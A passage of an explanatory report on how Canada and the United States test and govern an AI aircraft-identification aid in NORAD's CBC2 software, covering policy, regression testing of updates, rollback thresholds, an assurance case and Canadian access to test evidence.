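| Canada's defence AI strategy, 2024 | Ethical and trusted use of AI | Policy, without test thresholds |
| Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, Article 36 | A legal review of each new weapon, means or method of warfare | Binding on Canada, which is a party; the United States is not |
| NATO's principles of responsible use, 2021 | Lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and less bias | Political commitment |

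None of these texts sets a maximum error rate for identifying aircraft, so a programme that follows all of them must still choose its own.

Whether Directive 3000.09 covers an identification aid depends on what the aid is connected to. Software that only suggests "scheduled airliner" to an operator is probably outside it, while software that selects targets and passes them to a missile battery would be much closer to a weapon system. The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require a person to approve every shot, so it is weaker than many summaries suggest. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a Breaking Defense opinion article, Annett and Giordano complain that the directive establishes a need for human involvement without a doctrine for achieving it. They would build the commander's priorities into the software as limits and weightings. The weightings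 would then be part of the software under test, so changing one would be an update like any other.

The directive's rule on changes is more useful to testers than its language on judgement. When a system changes after its initial operational test, developers have to rerun earlier tests to check that safety features still work, and test any new behaviour separately. This would be a sensible requirement for CBC2 even if the directive does not apply to it.

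American policy also increasingly favours speed. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E promised to overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals to suit faster acquisition, so the 2024 manual may soon change.

Canada's government-wide directive on automated decisions binds departments, but it covers administrative decisions such as benefit claims. A NATO review board began work in 2023 on a certification standard that would turn the principles into checks, and the alliance's revised AI strategy of 2024 called for a shared network for testing AI. With an agreed standard, Canada and the United States could avoid arguing over methods. The standard would not automatically apply to CBC2, because NORAD is a binational command outside NATO's command structure.

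### Why an update can outdate a test

An operational test evaluates one version of the software, and a newer version can be released before the testers publish their report. CBC2's assessment took place in September 2025, and DOT&E expected to publish its findings up to six months later. If releases continued every three or four months, crews would have received at least one newer version within those six months.

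Test results can change a lot between consecutive software releases, so a commander who judges one release by another's result may be wrong. DOT&E reports that the Air Force found one release of the older software at air operations centres effective with limitations but not suitable, and the next both effective and suitable. Testing the first release took from October 2024 to April 2025 because its content and installation were complicated.

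An unchanged model can also behave differently when a component that supplies its data changes. The identification aid takes its speeds and positions from the fusion software. If new fusion software smooths tracks more heavily, a sharp turn may look like a gentle one. The aid may then keep the label "scheduled airliner" for longer on an aircraft leaving its filed route, even though the aid's version number has not changed.

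Small losses in accuracy can also build up over successive updates. A rule that lets each version be one percentage point less accurate than the last would allow a loss of four points after four updates. Testers should therefore compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. They also need fresh test cases, because an update can pass the comparison by luck. If an update that is no better has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 12 such updates passes is 46%.

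### One update, from replay to rollback

Firefly Aerospace announced in October 2026 that SciTec would add counter-drone sensor feeds to CBC2 (*Firefly's SciTec Expands Contract with U.S. Air Force*). In an invented case based on this, version 5 of the identification aid is in service, and developers have retrained it as version 6 to label small drones as well. The table shows which tests the sector would repeat.

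| Test | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authority rules, such as no identification without an operator | Yes, automatically | The test is cheap and a breach would be serious |
| Recorded traffic | Yes | Retraining can change any label |
| Simulated attacks and rare objects | Yes | Recorded traffic contains too few |
| Stability proofs | Yes | The old proofs cover the old weights |
| Radar measurement errors | Only for the new sensors | The existing radars have not changed |
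| Operators' reliance | Yes, at least a short trial | A new label and new confidence figures may change how people check |
| Return to version 5 | Yes | Version 5 may not be able to read data that version 6 has written |

Engineers run versions 5 and 6 on the same 10,000 recorded tracks. Version 5 labels 9,570 correctly and version 6 labels 9,650. Version 6 has fixed 200 errors and introduced 120. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the two versions were equally good, so version 6 is almost certainly better on ordinary traffic.

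But 300 of the tracks are slow objects, and on these version 6 fixed 5 errors and introduced 30, so its accuracy fell from 80% to about 72%. If the two versions were equally good on slow objects, chance would produce a result this bad about once in 90,000 tests. Perhaps the retrained model now classifies almost any slow object as a drone. Since NORAD has already had trouble with slow balloons, the sector rejects version 6 despite its better overall score.

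The developers retrain the model with more slow objects and submit version 6.1. Testers need new slow objects for the next comparison because the developers have seen the old ones. If version 6.1 passes, it runs for two weeks on live data without showing operators its labels. If it disagrees with version 5 on 3% of 10,000 tracks a day, testers will have 4,200 tracks to examine by the end. Checking them all at 3 minutes 20 seconds each would take 233 hours, but checking a random sample of 300 would take about 17. Such evidence should become easier to collect, since DOT&E wants to build diagnostics into software and use data from early releases in its evaluations.

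One sector then switches to the new version before the others. This limits the harm if the version is bad, but until the others switch, two sectors may label an aircraft differently when it crosses the boundary between them. Their displays should therefore show which version produced each label.

Before it switches, the sector should decide what would make it roll back to the old version. Any breach of an authority rule should be enough, but other signs need a threshold. Suppose operators overturned an average of 20 of version 5's labels a day, and the sector sets a threshold of 35. If version 6.1 is no worse, chance alone would push the daily figure above 35 less than once in three years. If its true rate is 40 a day, the figure would pass 35 on the first day about three times out of four. The threshold would fail if operators had started accepting labels without checking, because they would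 then overturn fewer labels even as the software got worse. The sector therefore also needs random audits of labels against evidence that the operators did not use.

Rolling back an update carries risks. If it takes ten minutes, it uses up half of the silent aircraft's 20-minute warning time, so crews need a procedure for working without the aid during the rollback. If version 6.1 also repaired a security flaw, returning to version 5 brings the flaw back. Developers can avoid this problem by releasing security repairs separately from changes to the model.

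### An assurance case for the identification aid

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A good one also lists what would prove it wrong. The invented case below supports the overall claim that version 6.1 is acceptable for suggesting "scheduled airliner" to a trained operator, who makes the identification.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
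|---|---|---|---|
| The aid suggests "scheduled airliner" for fewer than 1% of aircraft that are not airliners | No wrong suggestion in 299 independent trials | The aircraft in the trials resemble those the sector will meet | An audit of 100 such aircraft finds four or more wrong suggestions |
| Operators reject at least 70% of wrong suggestions | They rejected 80 of 100 in a trial | They check as carefully on a quiet night as in the trial | They reject 12 or fewer of 25 wrong suggestions planted in exercises |
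| At least 95% of checks finish within five minutes | One of 100 timed checks finished late | Each operator has only one silent aircraft at a time | Two silent aircraft appear together |
| The software, flight plans and records are genuine | The installed software matches the approved copy | Nobody hostile controls the computers that host it | An intruder gains control of the hosting platform |

If the first two claims hold, a wrong label survives for at most about 0.3% of the aircraft that are not airliners. The commander has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, because testing cannot settle that question. The limit for the first claim is four errors instead of one because a true rate just under 1% would often produce a single error in 100 aircraft. Each error still deserves an investigation.

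The third assumption will eventually fail, because two aircraft can easily go silent on the same night. The case should therefore limit the aid's use in advance, for example by requiring a second operator to take the second track.

A recent breach shows why the fourth assumption must be written down. Minadeo (2026), in *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach*, reports that intruders entered the US Air Force's Cloud One platform earlier in 2026 and that the Air Force discovered them only during a later upgrade. Cloud One hosts many applications, including some for command and control. The intruders reportedly reached its control plane, which administrators use to manage the rest of the platform. No mission-critical or classified system was compromised, according to the Associated Press, and Minadeo does not connect the breach to CBC2. But an intruder with that access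 might be able to change both an application and the records that would reveal the change. A sector that learned of such an intrusion would have to treat the evidence in the fourth row as unproven until it had compared the software with a copy held elsewhere.

### What Canada can see

Canada shares responsibility for CBC2, but the test evidence comes mostly from US organisations. The US Air Force manages the system's contracts, AFOTEC ran the assessment, and DOT&E planned a classified report on it. Canadian officers in NORAD may well have seen the results. Public sources do not show whether Canada's defence department has the full report, the underlying data or the right to run its own tests. US export controls also restrict technical data about military software, although Canada is partly exempt.

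Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that DOT&E removed its annual reports from public view, including some that had been available for years. Readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This risk is real because AI is good at combining scattered facts. But the change shuts out Canadian members of parliament and independent researchers, who could previously learn from these reports that CBC2's assessment had been postponed and why.

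How much Canada needs to see depends on what it wants to check.

| Access | What Canadian testers could do |
|---|---|
| Summary report | Learn the overall result |
| Results for each test case | Calculate error rates for Canadian conditions |
| A working copy of the software | Test it on Canadian recordings and compare versions |
| The model's weights | Attempt proofs and look for hidden weaknesses |
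| Training data | Check which kinds of aircraft and terrain are missing |

A working copy would probably be the most valuable of these for its cost. Testers can use it to measure how often the software is wrong without reading the code, and the supplier can keep the weights secret. Canada would need a new copy of each release, and enough time to test it before North Bay switches to that release.

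Arctic traffic is the best reason for Canada to run its own tests. DOT&E often attaches conditions to test plans because they cover too few environments, and it names the Arctic as an example. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 tracks in an American test come from the Canadian Arctic, and that the software is right on 80% of them and 95.7% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 95.4%, only 0.3 points lower than without the Arctic tracks. Readers of a summary report would probably miss the difference, even though a crew at North Bay would be relying on software that is wrong about one Arctic track in five.
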